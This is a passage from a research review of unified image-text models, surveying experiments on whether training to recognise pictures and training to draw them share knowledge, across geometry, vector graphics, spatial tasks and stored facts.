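Adding practice at drawing and editing diagrams to a model's training on geometry problems raised its accuracy on one benchmark, Geometry3K, from 59.9% to 65.4%. Training it to describe the same diagrams in words instead raised its accuracy to 63.6%, so part of the gain came from seeing more diagrams. On one of the other three benchmarks, describing helped slightly more than drawing.

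The second domain was vector graphics, where code specifies the shapes in an icon. The model learned both to write the code for a picture and to draw the picture from the code. Training on both tasks together raised the score for writing code from 80.6 to 81.7 and the score for drawing from 80.2 to 86.5. The jointly trained model also answered more questions correctly about what a piece of code would look like, without seeing or drawing the picture. The third domain was three-dimensional space. Training on drawing tasks, such as predicting how a scene looks from a new viewpoint, raised the average score on spatial questions from 57.2 to 59.0. Training on the questions also improved the drawing.

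These gains suggest that the model can use some of the same knowledge for both recognition and generation. The gain in geometry is the best evidence because it is the only one for which the researchers controlled for the additional data. *UMM-JEPA* (2026) summarizes earlier studies and reports that training in recognition seems to help generation more reliably than the reverse.

### Detail that recognition doesn't use

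A model with two image codes may fail to recognize a detail that its generation code contains. Ru, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Generation Knows*, using six models and 2,084 pairs of pictures that differed in one small detail, such as an object's colour or position. They measured how much each code changed between the two pictures and subtracted how much it changed for a meaningless edit of the same size in the same place.

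The generation code was more sensitive than the recognition code in all 24 combinations of model and type of change. It also more often responded strongly to changes that the other code missed. Scrambling the layout of the pictures reduced its advantage, which was smallest for changes in the number of objects.

Ru and colleagues then gave the recognition pathway access to this code. They compressed it into a short list of vectors and let the model's text positions attend to them while it answered. They did this with three models and compared each with a version trained on the same questions without the extra vectors. The models with access did better in all 15 comparisons, by an average of 3.6 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the model. On a test of small details, BAGEL's accuracy rose from 39.3% to 47.1%.

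The failure therefore came partly from a missing connection. But a generation code is mainly a detailed record of the picture and doesn't have to contain any concepts. The versions used for comparison had only one encoding of the picture, so a second detailed encoder might have helped as much as the generation code did.

### Drawing from a recognition model's own features

Kim and colleagues built generation on top of recognition. They took Qwen3.5-9B, which could interpret pictures but not draw them, and froze all its weights. They then combined the activity of all its image encoder's layers into a single code, instead of forcing the encoder to preserve detail up to the last layer. Using this code, a decoder could rebuild pictures slightly more accurately than a widely used VAE could. When the model used the same code to interpret pictures, it kept 99.8% of its original performance on average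 across 20 benchmarks.

They then trained a small drawing network, with 0.89 billion parameters, that takes the frozen model's internal activity at several depths as input. The resulting system, Integral, scored 0.88 on GenEval, a benchmark for drawing the right objects with the right properties. BAGEL, which uses about 7 billion parameters for generation, scored 0.82. Several other unified models scored higher than Integral on a benchmark of long prompts.

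After 50,000 steps of a shorter training run, the drawing network scored 0.41 with the common code, 0.31 with a code built in the same way from another recognition encoder, and 0.18 with the separate VAE code. More than half of the common code's advantage over the VAE code therefore came from using a code that captures meaning, and the rest came from using the code of the model that guided the drawing.

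The researchers also replaced that model with one trained only on text. This lowered the score by 0.13 points with the common code but by only 0.01 with the VAE code. The drawing network had access to what the original model had learned from interpreting pictures in both cases, but benefited from it only when the codes matched.

This is some of the clearest evidence for the read-out hypothesis. Training for recognition alone produced states that could guide generation, and the repair left those states unchanged. But the repair required training a large new component, so the result doesn't show that recognition models can generate images without one.

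The result is less clear when all the weights are updated. The full version of HiUni, built from Qwen3-VL-4B, averaged 75.6 on seven recognition benchmarks. The original model also scored 75.6, but the version of Qwen that, like HiUni, reasons in writing before it answers scored 76.7 under the same conditions. Among the unified models, HiUni scored highest on the Chinese half of a drawing benchmark (48.0) and second highest on the English half (47.7).

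### Facts that a model can draw but not state

A fact learned for one ability may still be unavailable to the other. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, separately, to describe them. The drawings failed about 6% of the requirements for an accurate copy, while the descriptions failed about 45%.

In a controlled experiment, researchers taught two open models to draw 600 invented people from their names. They trained only the language model inside each system, so the facts had to be stored in weights used for both drawing and answering questions. The models drew accurate portraits but did little better than guessing when asked about the people's hair or eye colour.

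In *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea with 350 invented facts, such as the number on a fictional player's jersey. The facts appeared only in the images the models learned to generate.

| Model | Draws the fact correctly | States it correctly | States it after drawing practice linked to answers | The same, drawing first |
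|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 31% | 9% | 17% | 21% |
| GLM-Omni | 54% | 15% | 27% | 41% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 61% | 20% | 29% | 35% |

At first, only SenseNova-U1 beat chance, about 16%, when answering in words. The third column shows results after the researchers used half of the entities to train the models to draw a picture, inspect it and answer in a single response. They tested the models on the other half. In the last column, the models drew a picture before answering.

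The pattern is especially clear for jersey numbers. SenseNova-U1 drew 88% of them correctly but stated none correctly. After the linked training, all three models still stated none correctly when they answered directly, but GLM-Omni stated 36% correctly when it could draw the jersey first. Drawing the jersey returns the number to the model as an image it can interpret, much as writing out a sum makes the result available to the lower layers.

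Knowledge also transfers poorly from recognition to generation. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) reports that models struggled to use new knowledge learned through recognition when generating images, unless they first reasoned in text. Integral shows the same weakness on prompts that require general knowledge, where written reasoning raised its score from 0.56 to 0.79.

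Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, taught models false labels, such as "apple" for a banana. Models that learned to misname pictures mostly still drew the right fruit when given its name, and teaching the false labels through drawing barely changed their answers about pictures. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two abilities rely on distinct representations of knowledge.

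That conclusion is too strong. A model could learn to write "apple" under a banana by changing only its last steps, without changing its representation of bananas. The experiments also resemble the reversal curse, as Aerni and colleagues say of their own. A model that learns to produce a portrait from a name gets no practice at producing the word "brown" from that name. The facts may also be stored too close to the picture output for the parts that produce words to use them. Something similar seemed to happen with Qwen3-32B, which could act on preferences before it could report them.

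### A picture of what the model has read

Patching can show more directly whether a state formed in recognition can drive generation. In *The Elephant in the Question*, Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026) asked unified models which continent the biggest land animal lives on. The models output "Africa" without mentioning elephants. The researchers then took the internal state at the word "animal", rescaled it, and inserted it in place of "thing" in the prompt "a photo of a thing". The models generated an image of an elephant, although no part of the system had been trained on this transfer.

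In five models, the state at the last word of the description produced the right object for at least two thirds of 13 to 16 such questions. A stricter test used pairs of objects whose descriptions ended in the same word, such as "trunk" for an elephant and for a tree. Four models drew both objects correctly for only 2 to 8 of 30 pairs, and for two of them this was not clearly better than chance. They did much better on words with two meanings, such as "seal", with 12.5 to 15 of 20 correct. A failure to draw the object doesn't show that the state lacks information about it, since the drawing prompt may not get the model to use that information.

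Braun and colleagues also used pictures to train these states. In one story, white bread spends three minutes in a toaster. They adjusted the model until the state at "bread" produced a picture of brown toast, then asked in words whether the bread was white or brown. Across 80 stories, Show-o2's correct answers rose from 36% to 50%, but were at 35% when the training pictures showed the wrong outcome. For HunyuanImage-3.0, wrong pictures helped almost as much as right ones (47.5% against 50.8%, up from 40%), so most of its gain depended little on what the pictures showed. The researchers tested both models on the same stories they had trained on.

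In another set of 56 stories, copying the trained model's states for the key word into the original Show-o2 raised its correct answers from 41 to between 47 and 49. In this model, at least, states shaped by image generation also affected its answers.

### What carries over to text

Language models read and write the same tokens, so they have no equivalent of the two image codes. BAGEL, however, has to re-encode its own drawing before it can read a number from the drawing. Language models also learn both abilities by predicting tokens, while many image models learn to draw by removing noise. The size of the interference in image models therefore can't be used to estimate its size in language models.

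HiUni adds fine detail near its output, which loosely resembles how a language model's output features select particular words. But choosing between two synonyms adds much less detail than generating the pixels of a picture.

The results about stored facts carry over better to text-only models, because Aerni and colleagues put the facts into an ordinary language model's weights, and text-only models fail similarly when they learn a fact in one direction. Wu and colleagues' third design could also be adapted to text, with one set of weights for the prompt and another for the answer, joined by attention. Researchers could then run the tests for shared representations on language models whose amount of sharing they had set themselves.
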